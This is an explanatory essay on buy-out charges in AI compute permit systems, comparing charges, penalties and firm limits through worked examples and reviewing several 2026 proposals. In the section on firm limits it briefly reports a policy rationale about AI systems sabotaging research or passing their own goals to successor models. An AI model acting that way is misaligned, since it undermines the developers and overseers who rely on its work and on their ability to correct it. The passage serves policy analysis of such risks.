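# Paying instead of holding permits: how to design and set buy-out charges in compute regulation

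## What does it mean to pay instead of complying?

A cap-and-trade system limits the total amount of some activity and lets firms trade permits to do it. Each year the regulator sets the total, called the cap, and issues permits that add up to it, each good for one unit. At the end of the year, every firm must surrender, or hand back, one permit for each unit it has used. Firms with permits to spare can sell them to firms that need more. Governments have used such systems mainly against air pollution. The United States has used them for the sulfur dioxide that causes acid rain, and the European Union for carbon dioxide. Some researchers have proposed the same system for the computing power used to build AI models, though no government is known to run one.

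The designer of a permit system has to decide what happens when a firm wants to use more compute than its permits cover. The regulator can forbid the excess, punish it, or accept a preset payment in place of the missing permits. That payment is called a buy-out charge, and a firm that pays it has not broken the law.

### Counting compute

In AI, "compute" can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation they perform. The amount is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, likens the total to the distance a car has covered. The totals are so large that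 people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations.

Regulators became interested in this number because it roughly tracks what a model can do. As training compute, data and model size grow together, prediction errors fall fairly smoothly. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

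Compute is also easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips, a few companies dominate the key steps in making them, and inspectors can measure how much computation they perform. Developers can estimate a run's compute before starting, so a developer short of permits would usually know in time to shrink the run.

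Measuring permits in FLOP has two weaknesses. Research cited in the law review article suggests that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute about every nine months, so a permit for a fixed number of FLOP would cover a more capable model each year. There is also no agreed way to count FLOP. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A permit system would have to pick one method, because a developer could be within its permits on the narrow count and well over them on the broad one.

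Governments' compute rules have so far mostly set thresholds that trigger extra duties, rather than caps on how much compute a developer may use. The first threshold was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The EU adopted its own in 2024, and California's legislature passed a bill with another, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A developer that crosses a threshold, set at 10^25 FLOP in the EU, must report the model, test it for dangerous abilities and monitor incidents, but may still use as much compute as it can buy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* defends thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. Sastry and colleagues discuss "compute caps", but they mean physical limits on how many chips can be wired together, one of several enforcement ideas on which the co-authors disagree.

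### Three developers and a hundred permits

Suppose a regulator caps training compute at 10^27 FLOP a year and issues 100 permits, each good for 10^25 FLOP, to three developers. Alder receives 40 permits and needs 30. Birch receives 30 and needs all of them. Cedar also receives 30 but plans a run that would take 50.

Cedar buys Alder's ten spare permits but is still ten short. Each of those ten units would add $5 million to Cedar's expected gain from the run, after the costs of chips and power. Alder and Birch value the compute in their own runs at $8 million a unit, so they have no reason to sell Cedar more permits. Cedar can stop at 40 units and accept a weaker model, or find a way to reach 50. Suppose the regulator notices every excess and sets any payment at $3 million for each missing permit.

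| Rule for the excess | What Cedar pays for it | Compute used by all three, in permits | Has Cedar broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban, obeyed | Nothing, but it forgoes $50 million | 100 | No |
| Penalty | $30 million | 110 | Yes |
| Buy-out charge | $30 million | 110 | No |
| Payment with make-good obligation | $30 million and ten of next year's permits | 110 this year, 90 next year if the others use all their permits | Depends on the statute |

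The ban keeps the total at the cap if Cedar obeys. But a regulator that cannot cut off the chips needs a sanction to enforce it, so most bans become penalties when someone ignores them.

Under the penalty, Cedar goes ahead, pays $30 million and is $20 million better off than if it had stopped. Under the buy-out charge, it pays the same amount and trains the same model, and the total overshoots by the same ten units. Only Cedar's legal position differs. Paying the charge meets its obligations in full, so the regulator has no ground for going further. If it pays the penalty instead, it is an offender and can still face whatever else the law attaches to an offense, such as a court order to stop or harsher treatment the next time.

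The make-good obligation requires Cedar to surrender the ten missing permits a year late, on top of the payment. Next year's hundred permits then have to cover Cedar's old debt as well as new training, so they allow only 90 units of new training, and the total over two years comes back to 200. That holds only if Cedar delivers the permits. If a developer went bankrupt first, or could put the debt off year after year, the overshoot would remain. The obligation also raises the cost of the excess. If permits trade at $1 million next year, the excess costs Cedar $40 million in all and is still worth having. At any price above $2 million, Cedar does better to stop.

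A legislature could attach a make-good obligation to a lawful charge or to a penalty. The European carbon market attaches it to a penalty. Under *Article 16 Penalties* of the directive that set up the market, an operator that surrenders too few permits owes a fixed sum per metric ton and must still surrender the missing permits the following year. Governments must also publish the names of operators in breach.

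### Why the charge limits the permit price

A buy-out charge affects more than the developer that pays it, because it caps the price of every permit sold in the market. Without the charge, Cedar would have paid Alder up to $5 million for each spare permit, because a unit is worth that much to Cedar. Once the regulator accepts $3 million in place of a permit, Cedar has no reason to pay Alder more than that. Alder could have made $50 million from its ten permits and now makes at most $30 million.

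Economists usually describe this device from the regulator's side. Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, define a safety valve, also called a "price ceiling", as the regulator's offer to sell unlimited permits at a preset price. For the buyer, buying an extra permit from the regulator is equivalent to paying the regulator for lacking one, and Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, treats the two as interchangeable.

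Stranlund also gives the rule in a form that carries over easily to compute. Let L be the number of permits and t the charge. Let v be the value to developers of one more unit of compute when they have already used all L permits. (In the pollution case, v is what it would cost firms to cut the last unit of emissions.) Two outcomes are possible:

- If v is no higher than t, nobody pays the charge. The permit price equals v, and total use equals L.
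- If v is higher than t, the permit price stops at t. Developers pay the charge and keep expanding until a further unit is worth no more to them than t.

The permit price is therefore the smaller of v and t. In the example, L is 100, v is $5 million and t is $3 million, so permits trade at $3 million and total use rises to 110, at which point Cedar has all the compute it wants.

The level of the charge therefore determines what kind of regulation this is. The cap holds nearly all the time if t is far above any likely v, but it hardly matters if t is far below, because most firms then pay. Jacoby and Ellerman give the example of Denmark, which capped carbon dioxide from its power stations at about 30 percent below the mid-1990s level. The charge for exceeding the cap was so low that generators were likely to pay it whenever they exported electricity at their usual rate. Jacoby and Ellerman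 call the result a tax with tradable exemptions. If t is slightly above the expected v, and v is as likely to turn out high as low, firms will pay a little less than half the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (2004) concluded that a safety valve moves much of the political argument from the target to the level of the fee.

That briefing for the US Congress listed penalties for excess emissions among the possible safety valves, alongside unlimited sales of permits. A penalty is supposed to enforce the cap and a safety valve to relax it, but for a firm that considers only money, a fixed penalty per unit with no make-good obligation is equivalent to a charge. Cedar pays $30 million either way, and in neither case will it pay Alder $4 million for a permit. Jacoby and Ellerman therefore call the penalty "formally analogous" to the safety valve and compare it with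 parking fines. Most drivers settle a violation by paying a standard sum, and the authorities keep harsher measures for people who refuse to pay.

A penalty resembles a buy-out charge only if the law fixes the amount in advance and makes it due automatically, and many regulatory penalties meet neither condition. If an official or a judge decides the amount afterwards, a firm has no known figure to compare with the permit price. An obligation to make good the missing permits later also weakens the resemblance, because exceeding the limit then costs the payment plus the price of those permits, discounted for the delay. For Cedar, that is $3 million plus roughly next year's permit price, and the ceiling on this year's price rises to that total.

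Firms may care about more than the money. Nance (1997), in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, objects when economists of law blur distinctions like the one between a penalty and a charge. He blames a habit, going back to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, of reading the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him if he is caught. Nance would use that viewpoint only where it demonstrably fits. A company may obey a rule because it is a rule, or because its staff and customers would mind a conviction. For such a company, the word "penalty" is itself some deterrent, which a legislature loses by renaming the penalty a charge.

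### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter 1984) is the best-known attempt to distinguish a price from a sanction. Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, thought that legal philosophers and economists each had an incomplete view of law. The philosophers saw it as a set of commands backed by threats, and so overlooked how much officials can achieve by attaching prices to conduct. The economists saw it as a list of prices, and so could not account for conduct that ought not to be for sale. According to a summary of the article in the May/June 1985 issue of *Regulation*, Cooter defined a price as money exacted for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden.

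Cooter's main point is that under a price, the cost to a person rises gradually as they do more of the activity, while under a sanction it usually jumps to the full penalty once they cross a legal limit. Someone who faces a price weighs each further unit, so a modest change in the price alters what many people do. Most people who face a sanction stay well within the limit, so making the sanction somewhat larger changes little, while moving the limit changes a great deal.

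By this test, the $3 million penalty in the example is a price, although it is called a penalty. Cedar pays $3 million for going one unit over and $30 million for going ten over, with no jump in between. If going one unit over meant losing the right to sell the finished model, Cedar would face a sanction in Cooter's sense, and it would care much more about where the regulator drew the line than about the details of the punishment.

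He offers a further test for doubtful cases. A price usually depends on the harm done and not on the person's state of mind, while a sanction tends to be heavier for deliberate wrongdoing and need not follow the amount of harm. The European carbon penalty has features of both. It resembles a price because it is a flat sum per metric ton, the same for a careless operator as for a defiant one. But operators must still surrender the missing permits and have their names published, which are features of a sanction.

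Cooter argues that officials should set a limit and impose a sanction for exceeding it when they know the right overall level of an activity but cannot measure the harm in each case. If they can measure the harm but do not know the right level, they should charge a price equal to the harm and let people decide how much to do. A compute regulator who is confident that 10^27 FLOP a year is as much as society can safely absorb, but does not know what damage the next 10^25 would do, is in the first position. A buy-out charge suits that regulator poorly because someone must set the dollar amount at which exceeding the cap becomes acceptable, and confidence in the cap gives no basis for choosing that amount.

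## What do proposals for compute permits say about developers who lack them?

Researchers who propose compute permits have written much more about how to distribute them than about what a developer owes for lacking them. Three proposals from 2026 describe permits that companies could buy. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Joel Christoph, February 2026) proposes permits for the most consequential training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would require permits for running finished models but not for training them. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends an agreement between the United States and China, called "Plan A", that includes permits for chips and robots.

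Other authors want limits that no payment can lift. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement with such limits. The team defends its compute thresholds in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

| Proposal | What it limits | Unit | How a developer gets permission | A developer that wants more |
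|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Compute, weighted by risk | Auctions and trading | Buys permits or risks escalating penalties |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Computing for users of finished models | Electric power | Free permits by formula, then trading | Buys permits or faces a harsh penalty and tax |
| Plan A | Growth in AI chips and robots | Chips and robots | Auctions within national limits | Buys permits or goes without the machines |
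| MIRI | The size of each training run | FLOP | Prior approval for medium-sized runs | May not train |

### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's proposal, a regulator would first decide which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute for those runs in each period. He thinks compute suits a permit market because cloud providers already meter it and bill by the hour.

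His main addition to ordinary cap-and-trade is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the result would raise or lower the number of permits the developer owes for each unit of compute. Banks must similarly hold more capital against risky loans than against safe ones.

Christoph gives no figures, but the earlier example provides some. Cedar holds 40 permits, including the ten it bought from Alder, and plans a run of 50 units. Suppose the regulator also lets developers pay $3 million for each permit they lack.

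| Risk multiplier | Permits owed for 50 units | Permits missing | Cedar's bill | Charge per unit of excess compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 0 | Nothing | $2.4 million |
| 1.0 | 50 | 10 | $30 million | $3 million |
| 1.2 | 60 | 20 | $60 million | $3.6 million |

With a multiplier of 0.8, Cedar can train at full size with the permits it has. Going from 1.2 to 0.8 saves it $60 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much on better safeguards. The multiplier also scales the buy-out charge. A charge of $3 million per permit becomes $3.6 million per unit of compute for a developer rated at 1.2, and at multipliers above 1.67 it exceeds the $5 million that another unit is worth to Cedar. A regulator could therefore set the same charge per permit for everyone and still make excess compute more expensive for riskier developers.

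With this weighting, however, the number of permits no longer fixes the total amount of compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, a hundred permits would cover 125 units of compute. Christoph describes the cap as a limit on compute, so the regulator would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved, or accept that it was capping risk-adjusted compute instead.

He also doesn't say when the evaluators would set the multiplier. Cedar needs to know how many permits to buy before it starts training, but the evaluators can test the model only once it is finished. If Cedar planned on a multiplier of 0.8 and the evaluators set it at 1.2, Cedar would be 20 permits short even though it had used exactly the compute it planned, and it would be too late to shrink the run. A buy-out charge would help here, because the other developers might have no permits left to sell. The regulator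 could also set the multiplier in advance, based on the developer's plans and past record, and apply the test results only to the developer's next run.

Christoph proposes enforcing permits with random audits and escalating penalties, which should make compliance cheaper than evasion. He does not say how often the audits would happen, how large the penalties would be, or whether a developer would still owe the missing permits afterwards. It is also unclear whether the penalty per missing permit would rise with the size of the excess or with each repeated offense. In the first case, Cedar might go a few units over and then stop. In the second, the first breach would carry the smallest penalty, and a developer that expected a single run to decide its future would have little reason to worry about harsher penalties later.

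Christoph acknowledges some difficulties. For example, developers might split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold, and the shortage of permits would give them a reason to try. He answers that banking regulators live with similar problems and that an imperfect price is better than none. This is a reason to have permits, but it doesn't help a regulator choose the amount of a penalty.

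### Permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi instead want AI companies to compute more efficiently, partly to reduce emissions and partly to help academics and smaller companies that cannot afford huge numbers of chips. Their permits cover only inference, the computing a finished model does when people use it. They think a cap on all AI computing would be unrealistic and damage research.

A developer could therefore train a model of any size without a permit. Bornstein and Bedi roughly estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer its users, and that training a single state-of-the-art model takes about as much. So the exemption covers a great deal of computing, and training is the kind that worries most other authors in this field.

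The regulator would give the permits away, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Each permit allows a certain amount of electric power, such as one megawatt. A company receives

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of FLOP it has been using, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an "assistance factor" that is normally 1. If the company itself needs power E for each FLOP, its permits cover F = A / E operations. A company that needs 25 percent more power than the benchmark can thus do only 80 percent of its usual computing before it has to buy permits. One that needs 20 percent less than the benchmark gets enough for 125 percent and can sell the surplus or save it for a later year.

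The regulator could punish a company that broke the permit rules the year before by setting its assistance factor below 1. At 0.9, the company would receive a tenth fewer permits. This resembles a make-good obligation, except that the loss depends on the factor the regulator picks and not on the number of missing permits.

Although Bornstein and Bedi call their system cap-and-trade, the formula does not fix a total. Each company's permits depend on its own use, so the number of permits grows when companies do more computing. They expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and the total number of FLOP to fall with it, but the formula does not guarantee that. If B and E both halve, the company can do as much computing as before with half the power, which would be good for the climate but would not limit compute.

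Bornstein and Bedi then try to prove that companies in their system would use fewer FLOP. Let x be the number of FLOP a company uses in a year and a the cost of each. More computing makes the model perform better, with diminishing returns, so they write the loss from poor performance as x^(−k), where k is a positive number. Without regulation, the company maximizes

u = −x^(−k) − ax

One more FLOP reduces the loss by k·x^(−k−1) and costs a. The company adds compute until the two are equal, at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

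Now give the company free permits for F operations and let it trade at a price b per FLOP. If y is the number it sells (negative if it buys), the company maximizes

u = −x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F

Since every spare permit is worth b, the company leaves none unused, and y = F − x. Bornstein and Bedi solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers, but simply substituting for y gives the same answer:

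u = −x^(−k) − (a + b)x + bF

This is the old problem with a + b in place of a, plus a fixed sum bF. The company now uses x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller than before whenever b is positive, because each FLOP costs the company both its running cost and the price of the permit it could have sold.

For instance, with k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of free permits, F, doesn't change that figure because it appears only in the fixed sum, but it does affect profit. If the company has free permits for more than about 8.3 units, it ends up better off than with no regulation.

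The numerical experiments are plots of these formulas, so they provide no evidence about how real companies behave. Bornstein and Bedi vary the running cost a, first with b fixed at 0.01 and then with b equal to the square root of a, and use is lower under the permit system in both cases. They also vary the number of free permits and find that a generous allocation leaves the company better off.

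The proof is correct, but it assumes the company can buy any number of permits at the price b, so nobody in the model is ever short. A buy-out charge provides the same unlimited supply at a fixed price, and the result would hold equally well for a tax of b on every FLOP with no cap. In a real market, the price would depend on how many permits existed. If the regulator issued more than companies needed, b would drop to zero and use would return to 10. The model also doesn't let the company choose its efficiency E, so it shows companies computing less but leaves open whether they would compute more efficiently, which was the purpose of the scheme.

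The paper mentions a penalty in its text but does not include one in its model. Any company that exceeds its allowance is to be "harshly penalized and taxed", but the paper gives no amount and sets no price ceiling. A ceiling is easy to add to the model as a buy-out charge of t, which keeps the permit price b from rising above t. Use then cannot fall below (k/(a + t))^(1/(k+1)). In the example, a charge of 0.0025 would keep use at 8.9 units or more, however few permits the regulator issued.

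### Permits for chips and robots

*AI 2040* is a story about policies its authors recommend, and the AI Futures Project stresses that it is not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the story's authors put the chance of such a plan happening at 3 to 15 percent.

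Plan A's permits apply to machines. The participating countries keep AI-run industry inside special economic zones and let the production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35 percent of the compute and robots, China gets 20 percent, and everyone else gets 45 percent.

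Accounts of the growth limit differ. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, give it as one doubling a year. The story's own numbers fit that better than a fourfold annual limit. If 5 billion chips are 35 percent of the total, the world has about 14 billion in 2032, and Hamamoto reports 60 billion for 2034, which is a little more than a doubling each year.

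In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau writes that governments auction the permits and that most of the American proceeds go to citizens as a dividend. Demand is so strong that permits become the main obstacle to expansion, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million American robots would be worth $16 trillion.

Even so, the figure may be too low. In this story the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and machines do most of the work by 2035. A robot that could replace a skilled worker, and work nights as well, might earn back $200,000 within a couple of years, and companies would bid accordingly. An error in the forecast would have little effect on the plan as it stands, because the price is set at auction, but it would matter a great deal if a government had used the forecast to set a buy-out charge. A charge of $300,000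 would look safely above the expected price, but if robots were worth $500,000 each to their buyers, companies would pay the charge and build far beyond the limit.

Plan A mainly tries to keep companies that lack permits from getting chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes that the two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check the deliveries. Existing chips would move to licensed data centers that the other country could audit. A company would then have no lawful way to acquire excess compute and pay for it later, so a buy-out charge would have little use.

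The planners expect to lose track of about 1 percent of the computing power sold before the agreement, and to find half of that later with satellite images. For the rest, Hamamoto reports, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to owners who come forward, rather than charging them. A fine would give those owners a reason to stay hidden. But a known reward for illegal chips might encourage people to hide them in the first place, unless it covered only chips from before the agreement.

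Under the plan discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, ordinary consumer chips need no permit at first. If their production surged to around twice current levels, the options would be to extend cap-and-trade to them, redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or combine the two. In the combined version, a manufacturer without permits could still sell as many redesigned chips as it liked. Like a buy-out charge, this gives the manufacturer a lawful alternative to holding permits, but it removes the danger instead of pricing it.

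A company with permits would still face a second restriction. Alexander describes a ceiling on how capable AI systems may become, which the two governments raise together at the same pace. No number of permits would allow a company to train a model above the ceiling. Plan A thus puts a price on the number of machines but not on the models' capability. If one of the governments broke the deal, the response would be military. Each country builds new data centers where the other could seize them, so a collapse of the agreement would lead to the chips being destroyed.

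### Limits with no price

MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to declare it, get approval in advance and accept monitoring, and the governing body could pause it. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that turns a general model into a useful product. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would allow exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

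The upper limit is low, at a tenth of a single permit in the Cedar example. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. A developer that wanted to exceed the limit could not buy the right to do so, because the agreement sets no overall cap for companies to divide among themselves, and one developer using less does not allow another to use more.

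MIRI's first reason for limiting compute is that it can be estimated before training. MIRI would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when the model might be impossible to contain. The same reasoning counts against a payment due after the run, because the dangerous model would already exist.

MIRI also argues from uncertainty, since nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence. The smooth fall in prediction errors is little help, because researchers cannot reliably convert those errors into practical abilities, and the trend assumes that algorithms and data stay the same when in fact they change. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if the agreement took two years to come into force, a training run at the limit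 would then produce a model that would have needed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard.

This argument for a firm limit differs from Cooter's. He recommended limits to officials who know the right level of an activity, while MIRI says it does not know that level and would be willing to change its numbers. Its case depends on the mistake being irreversible. Someone who thought a dangerous run could be undone, or that 10^24 FLOP was far below any real danger, would have much less reason to accept the limit. MIRI also concedes that a limit set too low would lose a huge amount of value.

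Other proposals for firm limits use different units. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 that would cap computing power worldwide and, like MIRI's agreement, sell no exceptions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which offers rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China, suggests a similar delay. For example, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The project's main reason is that this would postpone when AI systems can sabotage research or pass their own goals on to their successors. The public would also tend to get new models before the companies used them internally. The delay would slow progress more the faster AI was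 improving itself, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would give up little by agreeing to the rule.

The same proposal includes a limit that leaves room for expansion. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The government would charge nothing for exceeding that limit, but a company could lawfully add one unit of compute for capability work if it also added 14 for customers and five for safety research. The net cost of the extra unit would depend on what the other 19 earned. If customers paid well for the 14, a company might expand at little or no net cost, and the limit would slow it only while chips were scarce.

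## When is a charge better than a firm limit?

Cooter told officials to set a limit when they know the right level of an activity, and a price when they know the harm it does. A compute regulator may know neither. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the regulator has to guess. He thought economists vaguely preferred prices and most other people preferred limits, but he found no general reason to favor either.

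The choice between a charge and a limit matters because the regulator has to set either one before it knows what compute is worth to developers. If it knew everything, it could find the amount of compute at which one more unit is worth as much to developers as the harm it does to everyone else. It could then forbid anything more or charge a price equal to that harm, and developers would stop at the same point. In practice, a limit keeps the amount of compute the same whatever its value turns out to be, while under a charge developers use more if compute proves more valuable than the regulator expected and less if it proves less valuable.

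### A worked example

Suppose developers want compute beyond their permits. Once they have q excess units, the marginal value to them of more compute is a − q billion dollars per unit. The regulator knows only that a is equally likely to be 6 or 14.

Suppose each excess unit does harm of 8. Ideally, developers would use six excess units if a is 14 and none if a is 6. A charge of 8 achieves this without the regulator learning a, because developers compare each unit's value with the charge themselves. The best firm limit is two units, a compromise between six and none. If a is 14, the limit blocks four units worth 40 in total that would do harm of 32, a loss of 8. If a is 6, it lets through two units worth 10 in total that do harm of 16, a loss of 6. The average loss is 7.

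Suppose instead that the first two units are harmless and each further unit does harm of 100. Two units are ideal for either value of a, and the limit achieves this. Under the charge of 8, developers use six units if a is 14. The last four are worth 40 to them but do harm of 400. If a is 6, the charge deters them from using two harmless units worth 10. The average loss under the charge is 185.

| Harm from excess units | Rule | Units used if a = 6 | Units used if a = 14 | Average loss |
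|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 each | Charge of 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 each | Limit of 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| None for two, then 100 each | Charge of 8 | 0 | 6 | 185 |
| None for two, then 100 each | Charge of 12 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| None for two, then 100 each | Limit of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The table shows that a regulator who knew about the jump in harm could do much better by raising the charge to 12. But that works only because a is never more than 14. If a were 20, developers would pay the charge for eight units and the loss would be 510, while the limit would still be ideal.

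### The two slopes

Weitzman's general result depends on how much the marginal value of compute falls with each further unit, c, and how much the marginal harm rises, h. Let σ² be the variance of the marginal value, which measures how uncertain the regulator is about it. Assume that c and h are constant, and that the regulator has chosen the best possible limit or the best possible charge.

Suppose the marginal value turns out to be higher than expected by α. Under the limit, the amount of compute does not change. Under the charge, three things follow:

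1. Developers use α/c more units, at which point the marginal value has fallen back to the level of the charge.
2. Those units are worth α²/(2c) more to developers than the charge they pay.
3. The harm from those units exceeds the charge by hα²/(2c²).

Subtracting the harm from the value, and averaging over all possible values of α, gives the advantage of the charge over the limit:

Δ = σ²(c − h) / (2c²)

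The charge is better if value falls faster than harm rises, and the limit is better if harm rises faster. (Weitzman's own version describes the costs and benefits of restraint, with C″ for c and −B″ for h.)

In the example with constant harm, c is 1, h is 0 and σ² is 16, so the formula gives an advantage, Δ, of 8. The true advantage is 7. The formula overstates it because it allows excess use to fall below zero. When a is 6, the formula implies that developers leave two of their ordinary permits unused, but a charge on excess compute gives them no reason to do that.

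Uncertainty about the amount of harm does not appear in the formula. Developers do not respond to harm under either rule, so a wrong estimate of it causes the same loss under both. For choosing between the two rules, knowing whether harm rises steeply is therefore more important than knowing exactly how large it is.

A charge can fail badly when c is small, meaning that each further unit is worth nearly as much as the last, because a slight error in the charge then greatly changes how much compute developers use. In the example, with a at 14 and a charge of 8, developers would use 12 units instead of 6 if the value of each further unit fell by 0.5 rather than 1. When developers cannot find more chips at any reasonable price, c is very large and it hardly matters which rule the regulator picks.

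Weitzman argued that a charge can be disastrously worse than a limit whenever c is close to zero or h is very large, but is enormously better only under a narrow set of conditions. He therefore expected planners who were unsure of the slopes to prefer limits as the more conservative choice. In one of his examples, a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring far too few planes or far too many, so ordering the right number is safer.

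He also found that charges do better when there are many producers with unrelated costs. A single price lets each producer adjust to its own circumstances, whereas an official who sets a quota for each one will set some quotas wrong. Tradable permits have much the same advantage, so this is a stronger argument against a limit on each training run, such as MIRI's, than against a cap on total compute. The advantage is also smaller if producers resemble each other. The leading AI developers use similar chips and methods, so their demand for compute will probably rise and fall together.

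### When the most valuable runs are the most dangerous

Weitzman's formula holds only if value and harm vary independently, which is doubtful for AI. The abilities that make a model profitable, such as writing software without help, can also make it dangerous. Weitzman covered this possibility in a footnote, and Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, made it the subject of a whole paper. If k is the covariance between marginal value and marginal harm, the advantage of the charge becomes

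Δ = σ²(c − h) / (2c²) − k/c

A positive k, meaning that value and harm tend to be high together, favors the limit.

Suppose that each excess unit does harm of 4 when a is 6, and harm of 12 when a is 14. The average is still 8, and within each case every unit does the same harm. But two units are now ideal in both cases, so the limit causes no loss, while the charge of 8 causes an average loss of 5. Most of that loss occurs when a is 14, because compute is then so valuable that developers buy six units, just when each unit does the most harm.

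Under the formula, if harm is constant from unit to unit, the limit is better once harm rises by more than half as much as value does. A regulator could therefore prefer the limit even if it believed that harm rises more slowly than value. If the most valuable runs were the safest, the case for a charge would be stronger.

Something similar can happen with pollution. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (Berreby, Wang and Wang, 2021) models two economies that share a pollutant such as carbon dioxide. In the model, lasting changes in the cost of cutting emissions shift the cost and damage curves together, and these shifts matter as much as the curves' slopes.

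The choice also depends on how long a change in cost lasts. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate*, explain that temporary changes favor a price on greenhouse gases, while permanent ones favor a limit. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (2003) likewise concludes that prices usually suit pollutants that build up over time, but less so when changes in cost persist. For compute, one unusually promising project might cause a temporary change, while a discovery that makes every later training run more valuable might cause a permanent one. After such a discovery, a fixed charge would allow extra compute every year.

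### Permits with a ceiling and a floor

A regulator can also combine a charge with a firm limit. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, suggested issuing tradable permits, charging firms for pollution beyond their permits, and paying them a subsidy for unused permits. The charge puts a ceiling on the permit price and the subsidy puts a floor under it. Murray, Newell and Pizer (2009), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, describe three possible outcomes, depending on the demand for permits.

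Suppose the first two excess units each do harm of 3, and each further unit does harm of 10. The regulator issues two extra permits, offers to buy them back for 3 each, and charges 10 for each unit beyond those the permits cover.

| Demand for compute | Permit price | Excess units used | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (a = 4) | 3 | 1 | Developers return one permit for the subsidy |
| Moderate (a = 6) | 4 | 2 | Developers use both permits and pay no charge |
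| High (a = 14) | 10 | 4 | Developers use both permits and pay for two more units |

Under the combination, developers use the ideal amount every time. If a is again equally likely to be 6 or 14, the best limit alone loses 1 on average and the best charge alone loses 2. The combination does better because it follows the harm more closely. A regulator could go further by adding more steps, and Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, favors a tax that rises with the expected harm.

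Most later proposals keep the ceiling but omit the floor, which leaves the safety valve described earlier. Jacoby and Ellerman point out that, by the same reasoning, the regulator should also buy back unused permits at a set price. In the example with constant harm, offering 8 for each unused permit would raise the actual advantage from 7 to the 8 given by the formula.

*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) estimated how much the choice between a tax and a cap matters for climate change. Pizer ran a model of the world economy and climate with thousands of combinations of assumptions about growth, damage and the cost of cutting emissions. The best tax started at around $7 per ton of carbon in 2010 and brought an expected gain of $337 billion compared with no policy. The best series of caps gained only $69 billion. Because a tight cap became extremely expensive whenever the economy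 grew quickly, the best caps were so loose that they had no effect in more than three-quarters of the cases.

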